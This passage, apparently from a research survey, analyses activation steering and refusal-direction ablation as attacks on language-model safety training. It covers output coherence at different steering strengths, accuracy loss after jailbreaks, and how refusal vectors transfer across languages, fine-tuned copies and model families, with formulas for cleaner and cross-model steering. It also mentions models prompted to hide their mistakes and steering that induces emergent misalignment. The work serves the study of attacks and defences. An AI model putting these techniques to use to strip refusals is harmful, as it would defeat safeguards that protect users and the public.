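*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered agents towards honesty on tasks where they behaved dishonestly half the time. The share of honest outcomes rose with steering strength up to a point, beyond which stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but produced more invalid outcomes. These labels describe the agents' behaviour, not their intentions. None of these experiments steered a model towards malice while it used tools on a long task, and the results with altruism are a reason not to assume that reversing a helpful vector would produce a competent saboteur.

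## Coherence and usefulness of harmful output

Even when steering stops a model from refusing, the response must be readable, relevant and correct to help anyone do harm, and steering can damage all three qualities. A study that measures only one of them can mislead readers about the others.

### Why strong steering damages text

During training, the later layers of a model adapt to the kinds of activation that earlier layers normally produce. Strong steering moves an activation outside that range, where training did not shape how the later layers respond. The model still produces a next word, but it may have little to do with the prompt.

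Part of the damage is a matter of proportion. Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before a block reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Suppose the push is k times as long as the activation and at right angles to it. The cosine between what the block reads and the original activation is then

1/√(1 + k²)

Adding a steering vector half as long as the activation leaves a cosine of 0.89 between the original and steered activations, and adding one of equal length leaves 0.71. At three times the length, the cosine is 0.32, so the information about the prompt shrinks to about a third of its normal size and the steering vector makes up most of the block's input.

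Attackers usually add the vector at every generated token, and the model continues from its own altered text, so errors can build up. If steering had an independent 1% chance of derailing the answer at each token, only 13% of answers would reach 200 tokens intact, compared with 82% at 0.1% per token. A steering strength that seems to do no damage over one sentence can therefore derail detailed instructions, which tend to be longer.

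In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how far steering shifts next-token probabilities as three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generate text. At each position, they computed the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), between the steered and unsteered models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, the divergence roughly doubled over the generated text in Qwen2.5 7B and grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens in Mistral 7B. In Llama-3.1 8B it was about 19, meaning the two models' probabilities for a typical token differed by a factor of around 180 million.

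Steering is supposed to change the text, so a large divergence does not necessarily mean the output is damaged. Xiong and colleagues found that differences between the models shrank after the first few tokens, but they compared the models on fixed answers, so the steered model never had to continue from its own mistakes.

### The strength curve

Fan and colleagues built a collection of 1.4 million steered answers. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, sorted them into answers that lacked the intended concept, answers that showed it and still responded coherently to the prompt, and answers that were no longer coherent responses. Its labels agreed well with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). As steering strength rose, the first group shrank steadily, the last grew steadily, and the middle group grew to a peak and then shrank.

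The position and width of the peak varied greatly between concepts. For some, a small increase in steering strength took the output from unaffected to incoherent, while others had a broad usable range. The choice of prompt for a given concept mattered less. Formatting habits such as using emojis were the hardest to induce. With difference-in-means vectors on Qwen3-1.7B, steering toward them succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 23% to 24% for more abstract concepts.

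Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering by comparing activations from the first six generated tokens with and without the vector. On concepts outside its training data, it had an average F1 score of about 0.72, where 1 is perfect, and it was most reliable for answers that steering had made incoherent. This let them find a good steering strength without generating and judging full answers for every setting, and an attacker could do the same.

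Their concepts were ordinary styles and topics, but harmful compliance should follow a similar curve. The model mostly refuses at low strength and writes nonsense at high strength. The height and position of the peak between them depend on what counts as success. The counts below are invented, and each column covers 100 responses to harmful requests at one strength.

| Response | Weak steering | Medium steering | Strong steering |
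|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 70 | 10 | 2 |
| Is incoherent | 2 | 12 | 70 |
| Is coherent but gives no harmful help | 10 | 23 | 18 |
| Attempts to help but is wrong or too vague | 8 | 25 | 8 |
| Gives usable help | 10 | 30 | 2 |

Counting every response without a refusal as a success gives 30%, 90% and 98% at the three increasing steering strengths. An attacker who tuned by this score would choose the highest strength, which produces mostly gibberish. A judge that counts any clear attempt as a success gives 18%, 55% and 10%, with the peak at the middle strength. Even there, only 30 responses are usable, a third of the 90 that did not refuse.

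Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B and tested it on harmful requests. Only 1% of its responses contained refusal phrases, but Llama Guard 2 rated 15% safe, so at least 14% contained no refusal phrase and were still rated safe. Some responses of this kind correct a false premise in the request. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B first offered to help and then explained why the Earth is round.

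### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers usually assess the coherence of steered text by having a judge model rate its fluency or by measuring how much probability an unsteered model assigns to it. General capability is how well the steered model still performs on harmless tests, such as MMLU's multiple-choice questions or GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Usefulness is whether a harmful answer would work if someone followed it.

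A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Izawa and colleagues found MMLU scores almost unchanged at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent, so the small MMLU loss under random steering reported earlier is weak evidence that long answers remain readable. A defence study discussed below found the opposite pattern, with fluent text but falling capability scores. High scores for coherence and capability make a useful answer more likely, but a fluent, capable model can still answer a harmful request wrongly, either because it never knew the right answer or because steering disturbed its reasoning on that request.

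### Capability after ablation

Arditi and colleagues ran six standard tests on all 13 chat models before and after editing the refusal direction out of their weights, which is equivalent to ablating it at run time. Apart from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scores fell by less than one point on average, and most changes were within noise. The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family and for Qwen 7B, which lost the most on GSM8K.

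| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the benchmark's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to subjects that models refuse. The original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise when asked why the government lies about alien spacecraft, while the edited model suggested reasons for the secrecy. Removing refusal may therefore also make a model less likely to contradict the user, which would make its answers less reliable for an attacker as well.

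These results are good evidence that ablation leaves a chat model's general knowledge largely intact. They are weaker evidence about long answers, because most of the tests are multiple-choice. The tests also ran without the chat template, following the practice of a public leaderboard at the time, so they did not measure the models in their usual conversational setting. Arditi and colleagues consider each of their coherence measures flawed in some way. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a larger loss when they ablated refusal in reasoning models.

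### Ablation compared with addition

Arditi and colleagues did not run the same tests on models steered by addition. They compared ablation with addition, in this case subtracting the refusal vector at one layer, by measuring cross-entropy loss on answers that each unmodified model had written to 100 harmless instructions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so a higher loss means that the model gives the text a lower probability.

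Addition (here with a negative sign) raised the loss more than ablation in all 13 models, by 0.10 to 0.60 compared with 0.003 to 0.068. In Llama-3 8B, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with addition. These losses correspond to a typical probability per token of 82% for the original model, 81% with ablation and 64% with addition. Both methods removed refusal about equally well in this model, but ablation disturbed its other behavior much less.

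This is probably because harmless requests have little refusal component to remove. Ablation hardly changes their activations, while subtraction moves them by the vector's full length, outside their normal range. On harmful requests, subtraction moves the activations towards those of harmless requests, which later layers handle well.

The loss on harmless text may therefore overstate how much addition degrades output for an attacker who sends only harmful requests. The loss still matters for anyone who leaves the vector on for every request. Even on a harmful request, the code also subtracts the vector at the answer's tokens, which may have no refusal component to cancel, so some damage is likely there too.

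The gap between addition and ablation also depends on the text. On web text, addition was again worse in every model. On Alpaca's example answers, which the tested models had not written, addition's loss was no higher than ablation's in four of the five Llama models. In the first test, a modified model scores better when it matches the original model's wording, so part of the gap there reflects a change of style.

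For comparison, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests with compliant answers. Its loss on the original model's answers was then 0.273, between the losses for the two steering methods. Llama Guard 2 rated 8% of the fine-tuned model's responses to harmful requests safe, against 15% after ablation, but fine-tuning required collecting the examples first.

### The most disruptive part of a vector

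Azizi and colleagues asked whether the part of a steering vector that disturbs a model is also the part that steers it. They defined a loss L(v), the average of −ln p for a first token that signals the intended behaviour, such as the "I" that opens a refusal. A small change d to the vector v changes the loss by approximately

L(v + d) − L(v) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the slope of the loss at v, and H is a matrix of second derivatives describing how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Azizi and colleagues use "sharp" for the directions in which the slope changes fastest. Later layers amplify small pushes along these directions by amounts that vary from prompt to prompt, so the effect on behaviour is erratic. Finding the 15 sharpest of several thousand directions uses 12 prompts and takes under a minute per layer.

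They then subtracted the sharp part from the vector:

v' = v − Σ eᵢ(eᵢ·v)

where the eᵢ are the sharp directions, each of length one. The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so v and v' had a cosine above 0.974. Yet removing it cut the divergence from the unsteered Llama-3.1 8B by a factor of three to four.

To test these vectors as attacks, Azizi and colleagues subtracted versions of a refusal vector from two models while they answered harmful requests, 50 for Qwen2.5 7B and 100 for Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini judged each response as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal. The cells give the three shares in that order, in percent. (The published figures for the original vector on Qwen add up to only 92%.)

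| Vector subtracted | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 4 / 94 | 2 / 6 / 92 |
| Original | 56 / 12 / 24 | 2 / 31 / 67 |
| Sharp part only | 2 / 40 / 58 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Original without sharp part | 66 / 14 / 20 | 3 / 37 / 60 |

The sharp part was the least effective attack on both models. On Qwen it reduced refusals, but almost all the responses that weren't refusals were partial and incoherent. A search for refusal phrases could easily have counted these as successes. On Llama it made the model refuse every request.

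Azizi and colleagues conclude that sharp directions are noise that disrupts the model whichever way one pushes. In a further test that supports this, pushing along the sharp part in the opposite direction, towards refusal, made both models refuse 95% to 97% of the harmless XSTest questions they used. On Llama, both directions therefore mostly produced refusals, as one would expect if the sharp part disrupts the model rather than controlling whether it refuses.

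However, they rescaled the sharp part before testing it alone. If they rescaled it to the full vector's length, as their description suggests, it pushed along the sharp directions about 4.5 to 10 times as strongly as the original vector does. Comparing the original and cleaned vectors is fairer, and the gain there was small. The cleaned vector got full compliance on five more requests out of 50 on Qwen and one more out of 100 on Llama. With 50 requests, the standard error of a rate near 60% is about 7 points, so the test can't establish that cleaning makes a better attack.

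The Llama column also shows that success rates based on refusals can overstate full compliance. Subtracting the original vector reduced refusals from 92% to 67%, but full compliance stayed at 2%. Nearly all the additional responses were partial.

In both models, the sharp share of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction was about half that of the plain contrast vector, and adding the direction without cleaning produced 100% refusal. Their selection procedure probably favours directions with a smaller sharp component, because it rejects candidates whose ablation disturbs the model's answers to harmless requests. An attacker who uses that procedure may therefore gain less from computing H.

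### Steering without losing coherence

Another way to limit damage is to steer only the tokens that need it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared uniform addition with two selective methods. Let v̂ be the steering direction, ρ = v̂·x the component of an activation along it, and m the boundary at which a linear classifier switches between the unwanted and wanted behaviour. Both selective methods leave the activation alone if ρ is at least m. Otherwise, one moves it to a fixed target s:

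x' = x + (s − ρ)v̂

The other reflects it across the boundary, with a strength α:

x' = x + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Suppose m is 0, the target is 3, α is 1, and uniform addition shifts every token by 6. Three tokens with different starting values would end up as follows.

| Starting component | Uniform addition | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

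All three methods correct the first token equally. Reflection barely moves the second token. Uniform addition pushes the third token far beyond its normal range, although that token needed no correction.

Herbster and colleagues studied steering as a defence. They gave Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts with instructions to hide their mistakes from users or to dismiss people in distress, and used steering to push the models back towards honesty or compassion. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each trait and the coherence of the text separately, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level.

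At the settings chosen for coherence, the methods looked similar. On Llama, honesty scores reached roughly 62 to 77 with coherence around 87 to 89, and compassion scores reached 71 to 78 with coherence around 87 to 95. But uniform addition still lowered performance on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Reflection preserved capability best. The fixed-target method did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, many activations from ordinary prompts fell near or below the boundary, so the method altered them too.

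In long conversations, the models also repeated sentences and phrases from earlier turns, most under uniform addition and least under reflection. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, coherence declined under uniform addition but held steady under the selective methods, a difference that would not have been visible in single answers.

These formulas aren't specific to honesty, so someone could apply them to a malicious vector. How well that would work is uncertain, because Herbster and colleagues steered the models towards behaviour that training had already instilled, and steering away from it may be harder. Xu and colleagues' attack on refusal, described earlier, adjusts its push to each activation in a similar way, and most of its answers were free of language flaws. The incoherence that strong uniform steering causes is therefore a poor safeguard.

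### Whether the answers are correct

Judging whether a weapon design would work requires expertise, unlike judging whether the text is coherent. StrongREJECT's evaluator partly addresses this problem by rewarding specific and convincing answers, but it is itself a model and could still give a high score to a detailed, confident answer with an error that makes it useless.

According to *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the StrongREJECT study also found that jailbreak techniques lowered accuracy on MMLU questions. To measure this loss, Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, used various attacks to overcome the refusals, and counted how many of the resulting answers were correct. The questions covered mathematics and multiple-choice biosecurity knowledge.

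The researchers made Llama 3.1 models refuse by adding a system prompt or by fine-tuning them on refusals. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used a language model to reword mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered Claude's existing safety training. To rule out errors caused by the strange wording, they also reworded the problems to be about harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that Claude solved in that form.

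Let A be the unmodified model's accuracy on the questions, and B the accuracy of the attacked model on the questions it answers. The jailbreak tax is

(A − B) / A

Because B counts only the questions the model answers, the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack gets them. The unmodified Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. PAIR, one of the rewriting attacks mentioned earlier, had a tax of up to 91% on GSM8K, so at worst the model solved about 8% of the problems it answered.

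Fine-tuning the model to answer again and filling the prompt with many example dialogues both largely preserved accuracy, so the refusal training had not destroyed its ability to solve the problems. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy was lost, and larger models did not lose less. PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude on more than 99% of the reworded problems but reduced accuracy by up to 26%. In one published failure under the example-dialogue attack, a model explained its working in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

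None of the eight attacks was activation steering, so these figures do not measure its tax. The high values came mostly from attacks that rewrite or translate the request, which can lose or obscure information. Steering leaves the request unchanged, as does fine-tuning, which had a low tax. But steering also disturbs the model's computation, which fine-tuning need not do, and stronger steering disturbs it more. Ablation may have a low tax and strong addition a higher one, which would fit Arditi and colleagues' results, but this is a prediction.

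The GSM8K scores do not show how accurately a steered model answers questions it would otherwise refuse, because the models never refused those problems. A direct test would fine-tune a model to refuse mathematics, compute a refusal direction from the refused problems, ablate it and check the answers. Repeating the test with activation addition at several strengths would show how much accuracy remains at the strength where refusals disappear. The test could build on *The Jailbreak Tax*, which has a public benchmark, and *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026), which reuses its method on a Llama 3.1 70B model fine-tuned to refuse mathematics.

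Even a direct test would only approximate real misuse. A school mathematics problem takes a few steps, but a harmful project may require many correct steps in a row, so a modest loss of accuracy per step could matter far more. If steering lowered a model's accuracy from 95% to 90% on each of 20 independent steps, its chance of getting all of them right would fall from 36% to 12%.

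## Transfer across prompts, languages and models

An attacker can reuse a steering vector without extra work, so its usefulness depends on where it still works. Vectors transfer well to new requests and to most languages. There is less evidence on whether they transfer to fine-tuned copies of a model. A vector has almost no effect in an unrelated model unless someone first learns how the two models' activations correspond.

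### New requests and other jailbreaks

Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on requests they had not used to compute it. Even a combination of 20 random vectors chosen using one request worked on others. A harder test is whether a vector taken from one kind of jailbreak affects a different kind. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) collected 25 ways of altering a request to get a model to answer it. Some ask the model to play an amoral character, some forbid it to apologise, and some add the meaningless suffixes that GCG finds.

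One study applied jailbreaks to 352 harmful requests in four chat models. For each jailbreak that worked well, it computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between the requests with and without the jailbreak, measured at the request's last token in a middle layer. The cosine between two such vectors was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. If each vector is the sum of a part they all share and a part of its own, and all these parts are at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.5 means that the shared part supplies half of the vector's squared length.

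Ball and colleagues subtracted each vector from the activations while the models responded to 20 previously successful jailbreaks of each type. They also tested the vectors as an attack by adding each one while the models responded to 70 harmful requests. The table gives the range of attack success rates across each model's 12 to 14 vectors, next to the rate for a random vector of the same length.

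| Model | Vector subtracted from successful jailbreaks | Random vector subtracted | Vector added to harmful requests | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% to 13% | 66% | 34% to 83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0% to 14% | 57% | 43% to 89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% to 0.4% | 61% | 27% to 93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0% to 11% | 71% | 41% to 69% | 19% |

Each subtraction figure averages over every type of jailbreak tested on that model, so a vector that worked only against its own type would have failed against most of the jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues tested the vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes in three models, and it stopped every jailbreak in all three. Random vectors also stopped some, though partly by garbling the answer.

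The jailbreak vectors may have a part in common because every jailbroken prompt is longer than the plain request and contains extra instructions, rather than because they share a mechanism for suppressing refusal. Vectors from harmless rewordings of the same requests would have been a useful control. Adding the jailbreak vectors did work, which shows that they contain something that weakens refusal.

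*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones on nine types of attack, then tested them on a tenth. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. These results seem to be evidence against transfer, but the features that distinguish successful jailbreaks can differ between attacks, whereas a steering vector only has to push the model away from refusing. Earlier results also showed that how well a direction detects a behavior often doesn't match how well it steers the model.

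A more recent result, on a model that reads images as well as text, agrees with Ball and colleagues. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) presents a defence that removes a jailbreak direction from the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attack success rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points when the direction came from a different dataset, and by at most 1.8 when it came from different categories of harm.

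### The refusal direction in 14 languages

Safety training relies heavily on English, so a model might store refusal separately for each language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by using Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English requests into 13 other languages, with 572 harmful test requests per language.

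They first measured how often the unmodified models complied. WildGuard judged each response, after translation back into English where necessary. These are the rates for five of the languages:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

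Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba, a West African language with about 47 million speakers, is the outlier. The models rarely refused in it, and Wang and colleagues call it "safety-misaligned" in Llama and Qwen.

They then used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction from English requests, and ablated it while the models answered in all 14 languages. Compliance rose sharply in every safety-aligned language, in models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B refused less to begin with, its compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Ablation had little effect on Llama-3.1 8B's general ability, lowering its MMLU score only from 68.5 to 68.0.

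Wang and colleagues also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests, because many models appear to process other languages partly through English, which could have made English a special case. Ablating any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more across the safety-aligned languages in all three models they tested. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

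Ablating one language's refusal direction seems to work in other languages because the directions are nearly parallel in the layers where they are strongest, so removing one removes most of the others. Languages differ in how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are cleanly separated and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1 8B it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese. A harmful request in a poorly separated language may move the activation toward refusal but not far enough to trigger it.

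Adding the direction should then restore refusal, and it mostly did. Adding the English vector reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

A direction computed from Yoruba requests also transferred poorly to most other languages. It transferred better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do. Wang and colleagues therefore limited their claim to safety-aligned languages, but Yoruba was the only language they tested that was not safety-aligned, so the poor transfer could be specific to Yoruba.

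### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages that have little training data. Belarusian is close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is a form of Persian written in Cyrillic. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

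High starting rates make the effect of ablation hard to read, because compliance in Tajik cannot rise by more than 8 points. Ivanova corrects for this with

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

where c is the compliance rate. A Δ of 1 means that ablation removed all the refusals that were left, 0 means that it changed nothing, and a negative value means that the model refused more than before. In the table, each cell gives compliance after ablation, followed by Δ as calculated from the published rates.

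| Direction computed from | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) | 98% (0.81) | 99% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93% (0.93) | 96% (0.94) | 90% (0.13) | 97% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 6% (0.01) | 44% (0.26) | 72% (−1.30) | 85% (−0.93) |
| Tajik | 33% (0.30) | 72% (0.63) | 89% (0.06) | 92% (0.00) |

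The English direction worked in every language tested. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well, except on Bashkir. The Bashkir direction had no effect on refusal in English and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages fail to change refusal reliably in any language. That is right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English, which is a weak attack but well beyond chance variation. The large negative values for Bashkir also exaggerate the effect. In Tajik, the drop from 92% to 85% becomes −0.93 only because there were so few refusals to remove.

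The method is one possible reason for the failures. The procedure discards harmful requests that the model shows no sign of refusing, which in Bashkir and Tajik is nearly all of them. If few examples remained, sampling error could have made the direction inaccurate. The choice of layer may also have been wrong. At the layer that gave the best English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (a cosine of about −0.01), but the two were more similar several layers later. For Tajik, the match was best several layers earlier. Directions taken from those layers might have transferred better.

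The compliance rates can overstate the attack's success because they count every response that is not a refusal, including irrelevant answers from a model that barely understands Bashkir. Even in Belarusian, ablating the English direction raised compliance from 24% to 99%, while Ivanova's separate attack success rate rose from 16% to 91%. The study also covers a single model, and its author checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker.

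### What remains of universality

A model seems to use largely the same direction to refuse in every language where it refuses. The direction computed from English also works in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which are far less common in training data than Polish or Thai. But the direction can't be computed equally well from every language, because the procedure needs a model that refuses in that language often enough to show the contrast between refusing and complying.

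The failure hardly matters to an attacker, because English requests are the easiest to find and give the best steering direction. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already answers most harmful requests without steering.

The failure matters more to defenders who hope to add refusal in languages where it is missing. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ifebi and colleagues offer an explanation based on 18 languages and three models. In their account, a model refuses when its activation's component along the English refusal direction exceeds a threshold. In languages with moderately little data, the model still detects harm, but the signal is rarely strong enough to cross the threshold. In languages with the least data, such as Guaraní, the signal breaks down.

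They also searched for several refusal directions at once, similar to the cones described earlier, and rewarded directions that separated harmful from harmless requests in many languages. Only the main direction separated them. In Qwen2.5 7B, its average margin between harmful and harmless requests was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in other languages. The margins of the additional directions were near zero or negative. An attacker who ablates a whole cone found in English may therefore gain less from the extra directions in other languages, although Ifebi and colleagues measured separation and did not test ablation.

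They compared the sets of directions that classifiers use to recognise harm, and found angles of 40 to 65 degrees between English and other well-resourced languages and nearly 90 degrees for the languages with the least data. This seems to contradict the near-parallel refusal directions, but classifier weights need not point the same way as the average difference, so the two studies measured different things. The ablation results are better evidence of what an attacker can do.

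Two other studies are consistent with transfer being a matter of degree. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that refusal vectors transferred between English and Chinese in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right. The best vectors for the two languages also came from nearby layers and tokens. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), which uses steering to improve models' performance in other languages, found that transfer weakened as the languages' activations became less similar.

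### Fine-tuned copies of the same model

Developers and hobbyists publish many fine-tuned versions of popular open-weight models. These versions have the same width and number of layers as the original, so a steering vector computed on the original can be added to them without conversion. Whether it has the same effect depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the model's internal directions.

The most direct measurement of transfer between related models comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). It trained steering vectors to improve mathematical performance, then moved them between models such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned and maths-tuned versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave 38% of the gain that the model got from its own vectors, and vectors from the maths-tuned version gave 32%. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the instruction-tuned version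 gave 28%. Fine-tuning evidently preserves part of what these vectors act on, but an attacker who reused a vector on a related model would lose much of its effect.

Refusal vectors might transfer better than the mathematics vectors above. Those came from an optimisation that fits closely to one model, whereas a difference-in-means vector averages over many examples and keeps what they share. This is a guess, and a copy of the model that its developer has trained heavily on new safety data could behave quite differently.

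Malicious traits have also transferred from a fine-tuned model to the original, as when Zeng and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B with a vector from a fine-tuned copy. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its vectors by running identical prompts through a base model and a copy fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, then subtracting the activations. Adding these vectors to the base model while it generates text can induce emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow task to misbehave in unrelated ones, without changing the base model's weights.

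These studies mostly move vectors from a copy to its parent. Transfer from a parent to its descendants matters more to someone who wants one vector for many public models. A good test would apply one parent's refusal direction to dozens of its descendants and report attack success for each. An attacker can easily try the parent's vector and compute a new one if it fails.

### Why a raw vector fails in a different model

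A steering vector from one model cannot be added directly to another model's activations if the activations differ in size. An activation has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B. Cutting or padding the vector would not help, because each model learns its own arrangement of directions during training, so the entries do not correspond. If one model represented refusal along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), subtracting (1, 0) would suppress refusal in the first model and leave it unchanged in the second.

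Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that this can happen even when two models have the same width and always give the same output. Let φ(x) be the first model's activation for an input x, and let its output be w·φ(x). The second model has the activation Q⁻¹φ(x) and reads it with the vector Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

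Any change to the text therefore affects both models equally. But adding a vector d to the activation changes the first model's output by w·d and the second's by w·(Qd), which are generally different.

If two models' activation spaces are related by a random rotation, the most effective steering direction for the first model has an effect on the second whose average size is only √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

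Real models are not random rotations of each other, so Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on eight language models, divided into three groups of models with the same width. They trained 80 vectors that each made one model comply when placed before a harmful request, then tried the same vectors on the other models in its group. The vectors almost always failed on those models. They did transfer between models whose activations were already closely aligned, as the proof predicts for fine-tuned copies. By contrast, the text suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots.

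### Learning a map between two models

The remedy is to learn how one model's activations correspond to the other's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) runs the same neutral texts through models A and B and fits

h_B(x) ≈ M h_A(x) + b

where h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the two models' activations for text x. The matrix M turns a vector of A's width into one of B's width. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset b cancels and the converted vector is Mv. None of the texts needs to be harmful, which means that the conversion can work only if both models represent the behaviour along directions that M happens to match up.

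*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which moves vectors from small models to larger ones of the same family, instead adds the offset to the converted vector. By the arithmetic above, this introduces a constant push unrelated to the behaviour.

Other studies fit the map between models on different data. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses the vectors each model uses to score possible next words. Steering vectors transferred this way from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had mostly similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model. *PRISM* (2026) reduces each model's activations to their main axes of variation before fitting the map, and uses only harmless inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that different models' representations approximately match after a rotation. It fits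 the rotation on a set of shared concepts, then uses it to transfer vectors for other concepts. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages a direction over several models and reconstructs it in an unseen model family, using only that family's activations on a fixed set of reference texts.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on refusal in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They trained maps between the activations of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, covering all 42 ordered pairs. Most earlier work pairs each layer with the one at the same relative depth in the other model, but their maps let each layer of one model draw on several layers of the other, in proportions that depend on the prompt. The advantage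 over fixed pairing was largest when the two models came from different families, and pairs involving Gemma were the hardest to match.

Sudakov and colleagues attack one model with a steering vector from another. At each layer, they map the prompt's final activation from the attacked model into the other model's space, steer it there, and map the resulting change back, using a separate map for each direction. On AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, their method suppressed refusal far better than the other mapping methods. They treat a vector computed directly on the attacked model as the upper bound for any map.

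### Whether to transfer or recompute

For refusal, recomputing the vector in the target model takes less work than transferring it and gives better results. Arditi and colleagues computed the averages from one run of 256 short requests through the target model. Sudakov and colleagues ran up to 1,030 conversations through both models to train each map, and had to train a network and tune its settings for each pair. Transfer also requires computing the original vector and choosing its layer. It doesn't help an attacker steer a closed model, because fitting the map requires the target's activations, and anyone who has those can compute a vector directly.

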